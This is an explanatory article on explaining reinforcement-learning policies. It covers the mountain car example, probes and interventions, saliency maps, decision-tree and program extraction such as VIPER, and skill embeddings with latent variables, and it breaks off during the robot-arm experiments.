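# Explaining neural network policies in reinforcement learning: latent skills, hierarchies and readable cells

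## What is a neural policy, and what counts as explaining one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each moment the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In a neural policy, that rule is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Neural policies play board games, balance robots and steer vehicles, but the engineers who train them usually cannot say why a policy picks a particular action. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices.

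### The mountain car

A standard teaching example is the mountain car, which goes back to Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis of 1990. A car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach a flag on the right-hand one, with an engine too weak to drive straight up. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version in a public library of practice tasks, the observation consists of two numbers: the car's position x, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity v, between −0.07 and 0.07. The action a is 0 (accelerate left), 1 (do nothing) or 2 (accelerate right). At every time step the simulator computes

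v_new = v + 0.001 (a − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x)

x_new = x + v_new

The term with 0.001 represents the engine's force, and the term with 0.0025 represents gravity. A run starts with the car at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4, near the valley floor. If the car only accelerates right, the engine and gravity balance at a position of about −0.39. The car coasts a little past that point and rolls back, far short of the flag at 0.5. To reach the flag, it has to reverse up the left slope first and gain speed on the way down.

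The reward is −1 for every time step until the car arrives. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, so a car that needs 130 steps earns a return of −130. Gymnasium cuts a run off after 200 steps, and a car that never arrives therefore scores −200. For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which keeps the sum finite:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

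Formally, a policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The reward contains no information about reversing, so the agent has to discover it by trial and error.

A person can write a good policy for this task in one line: accelerate in whichever direction the car is moving. The engine then always adds energy to the swing, and the car climbs higher each time until it clears the hill.

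### Why a trained network comes without reasons

A neural policy for the same task is built from cells (most of the literature says "neurons") and looks nothing like that line. Each cell multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The output is the cell's activation at that moment. A modest network, with two layers of 64 cells between the two observations and the three actions, has 4,547 adjustable numbers. Training adjusted each of them to raise the return, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, explains the difficulty by noting that people specify how a network learns, but not what it learns.

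The trained network may well implement the one-line rule, or it may have learned a set of local responses that happen to agree with the rule wherever the car usually goes. Watching it succeed does not show which, because, as Barez and colleagues note, two networks can produce identical outputs through very different computations, one robust and the other brittle. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the same danger in models that give the right answer for the wrong reason, which do excellently in training and poorly in practice.

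So far this applies to any neural network, but policies add difficulties because their actions affect what they observe next. A photo classifier's labels don't affect which photograph it receives next, whereas a car that accelerates left will observe a different position afterwards. A small quirk in the policy can therefore carry the car into situations that training hardly covered, where an explanation fitted to typical situations may no longer hold.

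A policy may also have memory. Suppose the mountain car could observe its position but not its velocity. The policy would then receive the same input whether the car passed −0.5 moving left or moving right, though the two cases call for opposite actions. To tell them apart, the policy needs information about earlier positions, so designers often use a recurrent network, whose cells feed their activations back in at the next step. Explaining an action then requires knowing what the network has retained from earlier steps as well as the current observation.

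The purpose of an action may also become clear only over many steps. Accelerating left on the valley floor takes the car away from the flag, so it looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't see the whole swing.

Little research addresses this last difficulty. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorted them by what they explain. He counted 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. He guesses that the shortage of work on sequences comes from the influence of research on classifiers, which have no sequences to explain. That seems plausible, since several popular tools in the field were taken directly from that research.

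### Four questions an explanation may answer

Say the car is at position −0.7, rolling left at a velocity of −0.02, and the network accelerates left. Someone who asks why could want any of the following.

- Which inputs mattered? Perhaps the velocity did, and a somewhat different position would have changed nothing.
- What rule does the policy follow? Perhaps it accelerates in the direction of travel, here and everywhere else.
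- What does the policy represent inside? Perhaps the activation of some cell rises and falls with the energy of the swing.
- What is the policy in the course of doing? Perhaps it is gaining height on the left for a run at the right-hand hill.

Researchers don't agree on how to divide up the field, as Saulières found when he compared a dozen earlier surveys. A common division is between local explanations, which cover one decision, and global ones, which cover the whole policy; *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses it. Another is between policies that are readable by construction and explanations produced after training. Neither division has an obvious place for explanations of what the policy is in the middle of doing, which cover more than one decision but less than the whole policy.

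People can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues argue that this does not follow, because one formula can match another's outputs fairly well while relying on different inputs.

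### Latent variables and mutual information

Some policies receive an input that does not come from the environment. For example, a designer could give the mountain car network a third input, z, which is either 0 or 1 and stays fixed for a whole run, and train the network to behave differently for each value, say by finishing on the left slope or on the right. This z is a latent variable, a learned internal input whose value selects or shapes the behaviour. Its values have no meaning until training links each one to a behaviour.

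To check that z makes a difference, or to train for one, researchers often use mutual information. It measures how much the sight of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; B) = H(Z) − H(Z | B)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about z, in bits, before observing the behaviour B, and H(Z | B) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the car always finishes on the left when z = 0 and on the right when z = 1, an observer who sees the finish knows z for certain, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the finish matches z only nine times in ten, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The mutual information drops to 0.19 bits if the finish matches z three times in four, and to zero if it matches half the time, because the finish is then unrelated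 to z.

Mutual information measures only dependence. Swapping the two behaviours, so that z = 0 sends the car right, leaves the value at 1 bit. The value would also stay at 1 bit if the two kinds of run differed only in the third decimal of the velocity, which no human observer would notice. A high value therefore shows that z controls something, but not whether a person could say what it controls.

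### Probes and interventions

Researchers commonly begin studying what a policy represents internally by training a probe, a simple model that predicts a chosen quantity from the network's activations. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For example, one could record a layer's 64 activations over many mountain car runs, compute the car's energy at each moment, and fit the weights and constant that best predict the energy from the activations.

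If the probe predicts well, the layer contains information about the energy, but the policy may not use it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something that only correlates with the target. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. And a flexible enough probe can do the computation itself. This last problem is serious for the mountain car, because the whole observation is two numbers. A flexible probe could probably recover almost any function of them, even from an untrained network.

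An intervention goes further. The researcher changes an activation or a weight and observes whether behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The bluntest version replaces a cell's activation with a reference value, such as its average, which removes whatever the cell contributes from moment to moment. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score for this:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the cells) / (performance of the intact network)

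If a policy reaches the flag in 95 runs out of 100, but in only 19 when a certain cell is fixed at its average value, the cell's necessity is 1 − 19/95 = 0.8. To measure sufficiency, researchers keep the chosen cells and replace all the others. Specificity compares the effect on the behaviour in question with the effect on other behaviours. This comparison is needed because a cell whose removal disrupts every behaviour will score high on necessity for turning left, even though it isn't specific to turning left. A low necessity score is ambiguous because networks often have other ways to produce the same result.

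Changing a cell in a policy also has indirect effects, because an altered action alters every later observation. The effect on a whole run therefore combines the cell's direct role with the consequences of the car being somewhere else. Comparing the action before and after the change in one fixed situation isolates the cell's direct role, but shows little about whether the change matters for the task. Ideally, a study would report both the effect on the single action and the effect on the whole run.

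### Why one cell may have no single meaning

Many cells are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes probes and interventions harder to use. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that intervening on the cell changes the behaviour associated with each of those things.

For example, suppose a delivery robot's policy must track three unrelated facts with two cells, and training produces the following encoding.

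| Fact that holds | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Low battery | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Wet floor | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 |

Cell 1 rises for obstacles and falls for two unrelated things, a low battery and a wet floor. Someone who sees only that cell 1 is at −0.5 can't tell which of the two is the cause. Cell 2 rises for a low battery, falls for a wet floor and doesn't respond to obstacles.

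Yet the two cells together hold all the information. The three codes, drawn as arrows on a plane, point 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads off one fact by multiplying each cell's activation by the matching number in that fact's code and adding the products. If there is an obstacle ahead and neither other fact holds, this gives 1 for "obstacle" and −0.5 for each of the other two, and a layer that discards negative values is left with the right answer. The code works well only if the facts seldom hold together, because two at once come through at half strength, and all three at once add up to zero in both cells, exactly as if none held.

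Superposition means storing more features than there are cells. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis about large networks. Polysemantic cells are common, but superposition is not their only cause. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such cells appear even though the network has enough cells for all its features. Suppose a network with two cells stores "obstacle" as (0.7, 0.7) and "low battery" as (0.7, −0.7). Each fact could have its own cell, but both cells respond to both facts. So having few facts to store does not guarantee readable cells. Still, each cell passes its sum through its own curve, separately from the others. That makes the individual cell at least a real unit of the computation, and training may line features up with it for that reason.

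### How to tell whether an explanation is any good

One test of an explanation is whether it predicts new behaviour. The rule "it accelerates in the direction of travel" should hold in situations that nobody used to derive it. Gymnasium lets the user change the range of starting positions, so one could release the car at −1.0, outside the usual range, and see whether the rule still holds.

Another test is whether the explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing the network. If a cell is supposed to carry the direction of travel, reversing its activation should reverse the push. A rule that matches the policy's actions but doesn't refer to any working part of the network can't be tested this way, so it supports only limited claims about how the network works internally.

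The last is whether a person can use it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly with the explanation than without it. If they get 14 cases out of 20 right with it and 9 without, the gain is 25 percentage points. The same comparison can show how much the explanation helps people find and repair faults. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that is clear to a specialist may mean nothing to the person who operates the machine. It is also easy to settle for an explanation that merely sounds convincing, and Barez and colleagues complain that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

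An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. The full list of 4,547 numbers in the mountain car network predicts every action exactly, and it gives the right result for every intervention, since anyone can redo the arithmetic with one number changed, but it is useless to a person as an explanation. Anyone can use the description "the car is backing up to get a run at the hill", but it does not identify which cell to change or what would happen after the change.

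### Skills or readable cells

Two proposals try to close this gap. One organises behaviour into skills, which are stretches of behaviour, such as turning right, that the policy can produce on request. A latent variable z selects among them. The explanation of an action is then the skill it belongs to, which addresses what the policy is doing at the time. The other proposal makes the network so small that a person can state and check the role of each cell, as in a controller built on the touch-reflex circuit of a worm. This addresses what the policy represents internally and, if the approach succeeds, the rule it follows.

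Rudin and colleagues make the general case for building readable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. They find no evidence that interpretability itself reduces accuracy, but concede that sparsity almost always does, particularly in extremely small models. The readable-cell proposal depends on such models. It also leaves a gap between a list of what each cell does and an account of the car's behavior over the next hundred steps. Readable cells can replace skills only if someone can derive that account from the list.

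## What do saliency maps and extracted decision trees explain?

Saliency maps and extraction are more established ways to explain a policy than skills and readable cells. A saliency map marks the parts of the observation that the network's decision depends on, without changing the network. In extraction, researchers build a decision tree or a short program that copies the network, then read the copy to work out what rule the policy follows.

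### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that play old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Their method blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how much the policy's output changes. For a frame I and a patch centred on pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame and M is a mask that peaks at (i, j) and fades towards zero around it. The altered frame therefore looks blurred near (i, j) and sharp everywhere else. Both frames go through the network, which gives each action a raw score u before converting the scores into probabilities. The saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared changes in these scores:

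S(i, j) = ½ Σ (u − u′)²

Suppose the raw scores for up, down and stay are 2, 0.5 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1.5 and 0. The saliency is then ½ (1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, about 256 patches for an 80 × 80 frame, and lay the results over the screen as a coloured map.

The saliency maps use raw scores because this made them sharper, but it also means that a bright patch doesn't necessarily affect the action. If a blur raises all three scores by 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the probabilities don't change because they depend only on the differences between scores.

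Some of the maps contradicted what the researchers had assumed from watching the games. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent set up this shot, its map was bright on its own paddle and almost dark on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and this opponent behave predictably. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents played badly, the maps showed no response to the ghosts, so the researchers inspected the reward and found that the agents lost nothing when a ghost caught them.

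The researchers also tested saliency maps on a case where they already knew the answer. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added pixels at the top of the screen that gave away the expert's most likely move. Control agents received random pixels in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but could clearly do so from the saliency maps. In a survey, 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout. 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and 58.1% did after seeing the saliency maps.

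This is good evidence that the maps can reveal when an agent depends on particular pixels. The conclusion about Pong goes further, to what the agent has learned. Testing that would take another experiment, such as changing the ball's path halfway through the sequence.

The maps also cover only the current frame, although these agents had memory. Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory's contents by 1% and found that the output changed most just before the ball met the paddle. They admit that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at such moments.

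### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how often researchers test what they infer from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims about agents in 11 of them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then ran their own tests with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. Moving a wall of bricks inside the game produces an ordinary frame, whereas blurring a patch produces a picture that the real game would never show, and a network's response to it may mean little. They stated each claim in the same form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. If the claim is right,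 the saliency should follow the objects when the researcher moves them. They checked three claims on agents without memory, using three kinds of saliency map, including the blur method.

The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and their saliency maps are bright around it, so people say that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues slid the wall sideways with the tunnel intact. The saliency on the tunnel depended heavily on its position, fading as the tunnel moved left and growing as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

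The second came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the saliency maps are bright on the displayed score. To test whether the agent uses the score to guide its route, Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or counted it down from 3,000. The agent's play suffered to different degrees, but the saliency on the score followed nearly the same course as before. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 across the four interventions and was statistically significant for only one.

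The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, which would suggest that the agent watches for nearby enemies. In 1,000 recorded frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with a couple of them negative, as expected. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04.

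Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but should not serve as explanations by themselves. Their results cast more doubt on the claims people draw from the maps than on the maps themselves. In Breakout, a second set of maps exposed a mistaken claim by showing that the network responded differently to a tunnel in another place. The result for the Amidar score is more damaging to the maps, since they hardly changed while the agent's play got worse. At best, a map supports statements such as "blurring this patch changes the scores by this much". A claim that the agent aims at or avoids something needs an experiment on the game.

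### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each leading to another test or to an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for fitting such a tree to a trained network.

1. Run the network on the task and record each state with the action that the network takes.
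2. Weight each state by how much a mistake there could cost.
3. Draw a sample from the records in proportion to the weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree on the task. Record the states it reaches, and label each with the action that the network would have taken.
5. Add these records to the earlier ones and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 4 comes from an older algorithm called DAgger. A small tree makes mistakes that lead to states the network never visits. A tree fitted only to the network's runs would have no training examples from those states.

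The weighting is VIPER's addition. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the return the network can expect if it takes action a once and then continues as usual, V(s) is the return if it takes the action it would choose itself, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose the mountain car is near the top of the right-hand hill. Accelerating right finishes the run in 10 more steps, while the worst action makes the car fall short and take another swing, for 70 steps in total. The returns are −10 and −70, so the weight is 60. On the valley floor, the two returns might be −110 and −112, for a weight of 2. A record of the first state is 30 times as likely to enter the sample as a record of the second, so the tree uses more of its tests to choose the right action in states like the first.

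For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers instead of pixels. VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won all 21 points, as the network did. DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. On cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single test got a perfect score. The policy for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, was much harder to copy. Its tree grew to 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

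Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. On a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. But a theorem prover found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one condition to the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

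The original network did not lose from that starting position, so someone who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a weakness it did not have. The final proof also applies only to the tree, and the network may still have faults.

Large trees are also hard to read. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 end points, each with its own rule. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can list the tests behind one of VIPER's actions but can't work through a deep tree unaided. Such a tree gives usable local explanations but a poor global one.

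### A two-split tree for the mountain car

Here is a small tree for the mountain car, with two tests.

- If the velocity is zero or more, accelerate right.
- Otherwise, if the position is below −0.9, accelerate right.
- Otherwise, accelerate left.

The first test applies the familiar rule of pushing in the direction of travel. The second ends the leftward swing early. A car that turns back at −0.9 is already high enough to clear the right-hand hill with the engine's help, so climbing further would waste time.

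*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives a linear policy for this task that was copied from a network, so it can stand in for a network in a comparison with the tree. The policy lets some fast-moving cars coast, and accelerates the rest left when v < 0.044x + 0.013 and right otherwise. The border between left and right is a sloping line on a plot of velocity against position. The tree tests one number at a time, so its borders can only run parallel to the axes. With two tests, it can only approximate the slope by a staircase with very few steps.

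| Position | Velocity | Linear policy | Two-split tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.02 | left | left |
| −0.7 | −0.01 | right | left |
| −0.95 | −0.035 | left | right |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | left | right |

The last row has the largest consequences. Under the mountain car equations, the tree brings the car from that state to the flag in 11 steps. The linear policy pushes left, so the car stops near 0.375 and rolls back into the valley for another swing. The tree is the better policy here, but it is a false explanation of the linear policy, because anyone relying on it would predict that the linear policy is about to reach the flag.

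Researchers who recorded only the linear policy's own runs could easily miss this disagreement, because the policy's successful climbs pass 0.3 at a higher speed. The tree's runs can pass 0.3 at a speed of about 0.02, so VIPER's fourth step could well reveal the problem. But a tree limited to two tests is already using both, so it can't add one to fix the problem. More tests would make the tree a more accurate copy of the policy but harder to read.

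### Programs and trees trained by reward

A program can contain arithmetic and refer to earlier observations, so it can express some rules far more compactly than a tree. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for such programs, guided by a network. A person first writes a template, called a sketch, that limits the program's form. The algorithm then tries programs similar to its current best one and prefers those whose actions are closest to the network's. Much like VIPER, it also collects new situations from the program's own runs.

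They tested this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. One program for acceleration uses only two of the 29 available sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. It then uses a standard control-engineering formula to calculate the acceleration from the current gap between the engine speed and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in engine speed. The programs were slower than the network, with laps of 61.6 seconds against 54.3 on one track, and 2 minutes 39 seconds against 1 minute 50 on a harder one. But on four new tracks, the programs finished and the networks crashed.

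Verma and colleagues also report a mountain car program with only two tests and an average return of −108.06, against −84.73 for the network. With Gymnasium's numbering of the actions, the printed program accelerates left when the position is below 0.2498 and the velocity is above 0.0035, and right otherwise. This pushes against the car's motion almost everywhere, so it could not have earned the reported return. One inequality sign is probably a misprint. A reader can work this out in a few minutes, but could not realistically find a misprint among 4,547 weights.

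Researchers can also train a tree by reward without copying a network. The tree is then the policy itself, so there is no network for it to misrepresent. Training is difficult because a small change to a test's threshold usually has no effect until it flips an action, so gradual adjustment gets little feedback. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with one such method, fitted Q iteration, on cart-pole, and found that fitted Q iteration had reached a return of 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 runs. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) nevertheless favours direct optimisation, on the grounds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best performance possible for their size.

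### How the readable policies compare

The racing result suggested that programs generalize better than networks to unfamiliar situations. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs transferred well because they drove slowly. They retrained the networks with half the weight on forward speed in the reward. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to finish the easier training track, and of those, 76% also finished one new track and 69% the other. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four also finished both new tracks. They averaged 2:24 on their training track, faster than the program's 2:39.

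Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in Karel, a grid world in which a robot moves around and picks up markers. Earlier networks had failed when the grid grew from at most 12 × 12 squares to 100 × 100. They gave a plain network the same narrow view as the programs, limited to the squares around the robot, plus its last action. This network got perfect scores on four of five tasks on the large grid, while the programs from the earlier work did so on two.

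So part of the programs' advantage came from cautious driving and a short list of inputs, which networks can also have. Programs may still do better on tasks that require an organised memory. In a large maze with few walls, a search algorithm written by a language model solved every case, while networks averaged about 0.1 out of 1. But that was a single run, and the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares.

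Kohler and colleagues made a much broader comparison, copying expert networks into about 40,000 smaller policies: linear rules, ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and networks with at most two layers of 16 cells. They rewrote every policy as a plain Python program and measured the program's size in bytes and the time it took to choose an action. They used size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy, and time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand.

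Networks ranked differently on the two measures. Trees were quicker to run, because each action uses only one path through the tree, but a small network could take up less space. No kind of policy was best on every task. The best balance of performance and readability came from a small network on a simulated moon landing and from a tree on Pong. Fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 input numbers, and half-cheetah, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180.

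These measurements did not involve human readers. Kohler and colleagues point out that the results resemble those of earlier user studies, but the time a processor needs is only a rough guide to what a person understands. They also trained every small policy by imitation, so a tree trained directly on reward might do better on Seaquest.

### Should the readable policy replace the network?

Every disagreement between the network and its copy is a possible error in the explanation if the network stays in use, but if the copy replaces it, disagreements matter only when they reduce performance. Rudin and colleagues, who favour replacement, warn that an explanation can make people trust an opaque model without good reason. They expect readable alternatives to exist for many problems, because a problem often has many models of roughly equal accuracy and some of these are likely to be simple. They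 also argue that readability improves accuracy in practice because people can find and correct faults, as in the repair of the simplified Pong tree.

Critics can object that readable policies perform worse on hard tasks. The racing programs were about 7 seconds a lap slower than the neural network on one track and almost 50 seconds slower on the other. On half-cheetah, even a tree of nearly 10,000 nodes scored below the network.

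They can also object that many of these policies depend on inputs that someone has prepared. VIPER's Pong tree received positions and velocities, and Kohler and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that supplies a list of objects. Other systems get that list from a neural network that detects objects on the screen. The tree then explains only what the policy does with the list, so if the detector loses the ball, reading the tree will not reveal why. Programs may also require human knowledge in another form. Without a sketch, Verma and colleagues' search ran for twelve hours without finding a program that could complete a lap.

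Rudin and colleagues accept that networks currently have an advantage on raw data such as images, and say that interpretability means something different there. Their case for replacing networks is therefore strongest where a few meaningful numbers describe the situation, as in the mountain car or cart-pole. Nobody in these comparisons has produced a readable replacement for a whole system that acts on pixels. Less drastic options are to keep a small network and fit trees to its individual cells, or to use readable rules only for the upper level of a policy.

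Most of these substitutes explain one action at a time without identifying the longer manoeuvre it belongs to. One exception is the state-machine policy, which Rajabpour and colleagues tested on leaving a tight parking space. It has a few modes, such as "forward and left" or "back and right", and simple conditions for switching between them, such as coming within 0.30 of the car in front. A reader can see from the current mode what the car is in the middle of doing. But only 2 of 30 such policies succeeded from all 100 test starts, and their average success rate was 16%. The neural policies averaged 18%, and none succeeded from all 100.

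## How does a policy learn a space of skills?

A skill lasts for many actions, like a mode of a state-machine policy. Researchers write a neural policy with a latent variable z as π(a|s,z), the probability of action a in situation s for a given z. The variable can be one of a set of labels, for example six, or a point in a continuous space.

### Why a network may ignore z

The mountain car can reach the flag whether it first pushes left or right. Suppose z is 0 or 1, and the designer wants the policy to learn a different first push for each value. Ordinary training may not produce this. One first push usually leads to the flag slightly faster, so it earns more reward for both values of z, and a network whose output doesn't depend on z can earn the highest return. Even if the two were equally fast, learning both would earn no extra reward.

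Hausman, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Embedding Space for Transferable Robot Skills*, presented a way to prevent this. The workshop version, *Learning Skill Embeddings for Transferable Robot Skills*, sets out the derivation and experiments. It notes that a latent variable lets a policy represent several solutions but doesn't ensure that the policy learns them.

### Three networks and one objective

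Hausman and colleagues use a set of training tasks, each with its own reward. At the start of each run, they pick a task t at random and then use three networks together.

- The embedding network p(z|t) turns the task's number into a probability distribution over z. In the robot experiments, z consists of three numbers drawn from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the task.
- The policy π(a|s,z) chooses the actions. It receives z but not the task's number, so it can learn which task it faces only through z.
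- The inference network q(z|a,s^H) tries to recover z from the current action and a short stretch of recent situations, s^H. It doesn't receive the task's number either, so the behaviour alone has to reveal z.

Because the policy needs z to tell the tasks apart, it can't ignore z completely. It can still ignore the differences between values of z drawn for the same task, and would then learn one solution per task. The objective that discourages this is

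L = E[ Σ γ^i ( r_t(s_i, a_i) + α₂ log q(z|a_i, s_i^H) + α₃ H[π(a|s_i, z)] ) ] + α₁ E[ H[p(z|t)] ]

The term r_t is the ordinary reward for the current task. The term log q is highest when the inference network assigns a high probability to the z that was in use, so it rewards the policy for behaving in visibly different ways under different values of z. H[π(a|s,z)] is the uncertainty about the action once z is known, and it rewards some randomness within each skill. H[p(z|t)] is the uncertainty about z once the task is known, and it stops the embedding network from giving each task a single point in the skill space. For the robot tasks, α₁ and α₃ were 0.0001 and α₂ was 0.00001.

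### Where the extra terms come from

Hausman and colleagues obtained these terms from a single bonus, the entropy (uncertainty) of the policy's actions in a given situation and task, which rewards a policy for spreading probability over several actions. Computing this entropy directly is impractical because the probability of an action depends on every z that could have produced it. They therefore derived a lower bound, which never exceeds the true entropy and is easier to compute.

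Take one situation and one task, and leave both out of the notation. For any z that could have produced action a,

p(a) = p(a, z) / p(z|a)

Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over actions and values of z gives

H[a] = E[log p(z|a)] − E[log p(a, z)]

The awkward part is p(z|a), the true probability of each z given the action. If the inference network's estimate q(z|a) replaces it, the average can only fall, since no estimate predicts z better on average than the true probabilities do. Therefore

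H[a] ≥ E[log q(z|a)] − E[log p(a, z)]

The system draws z from p(z|t) and then an action from π(a|s,z), so p(a, z) is the product of the two. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and the last term splits into two entropies:

H[a] ≥ E[log q(z|a)] + H[p(z|t)] + E[H[π(a|s,z)]]

These are the three extra terms of the objective. The gap between the two sides is the inference network's average error, measured as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the network's estimate. The bound gives the terms equal weight, but the training objective weights them separately. The workshop paper also extends the derivation from one action to whole sequences.

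The mountain car at rest on the valley floor shows what the bound rewards. In this example, z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the only actions are the two pushes, and entropy is measured with natural logarithms, so an even choice between two options has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Policy | log q | Entropy of z | Entropy of action given z | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left if z = 0, right if z = 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
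| Always left | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Left or right at random | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The policy that always pushes left gets nothing from the bound. But pushing at random scores as well as using z properly, so the bound alone doesn't force the network to use z. The task reward usually favors using z, because a car that keeps pushing at random climbs badly, while one that follows either opening consistently can still reach the flag.

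Hausman and colleagues tested the effect of the extra terms in a small experiment where the policy pushed a simulated mass to a goal on the left or right. Without the extra terms, the inference network could predict only the average value of z, so the movement gave no information about which value was in use. With them, the paths varied more and were easy to tell apart.

### What the robot could do with its skills

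Two other simple tests concerned the number of skills. In one, a mass could earn the same reward at any of four goals. The policy found all four when z consisted of on-off values, but when z came from a bell curve, it found various paths to only two of them. The designer's choice of skill space can thus limit what the policy learns. In the other test, Hausman and colleagues trained on four tasks, two of which were identical but not marked as such. The embedding network gave these two almost the same distribution over z. They conclude that the method can find the minimum number of skills for a set of tasks, but one duplicate among four tasks is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

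The main experiments used a simulated robot arm and a block. The arm learned two tasks together and then faced a new one. For the new task, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a new network that picked z from the current observation. (Such an upper level turns the system into a hierarchical policy.)

| New task | Training tasks |
|---|---|
| Spring-wall: pull a block on a spring around a wall to a goal | Bring a block on a spring to a goal with no wall; bring a free block to a goal behind a wall |
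| L-wall: push a block around an L-shaped wall to a goal | Push a block to a goal with no wall; lift a block |
| Rail-push: lift a block along the side of a table, then push it to the centre | Lift a block on a rail with no table; push a block that starts on the table |

On the spring-wall and L-wall tasks, the arm earned a reward only when the block was close to the goal, so it rarely earned any by exploring at random. Hausman and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives: learning the new task from scratch, switching between the training tasks by number without a skill space, and using a skill space trained without the inference network.

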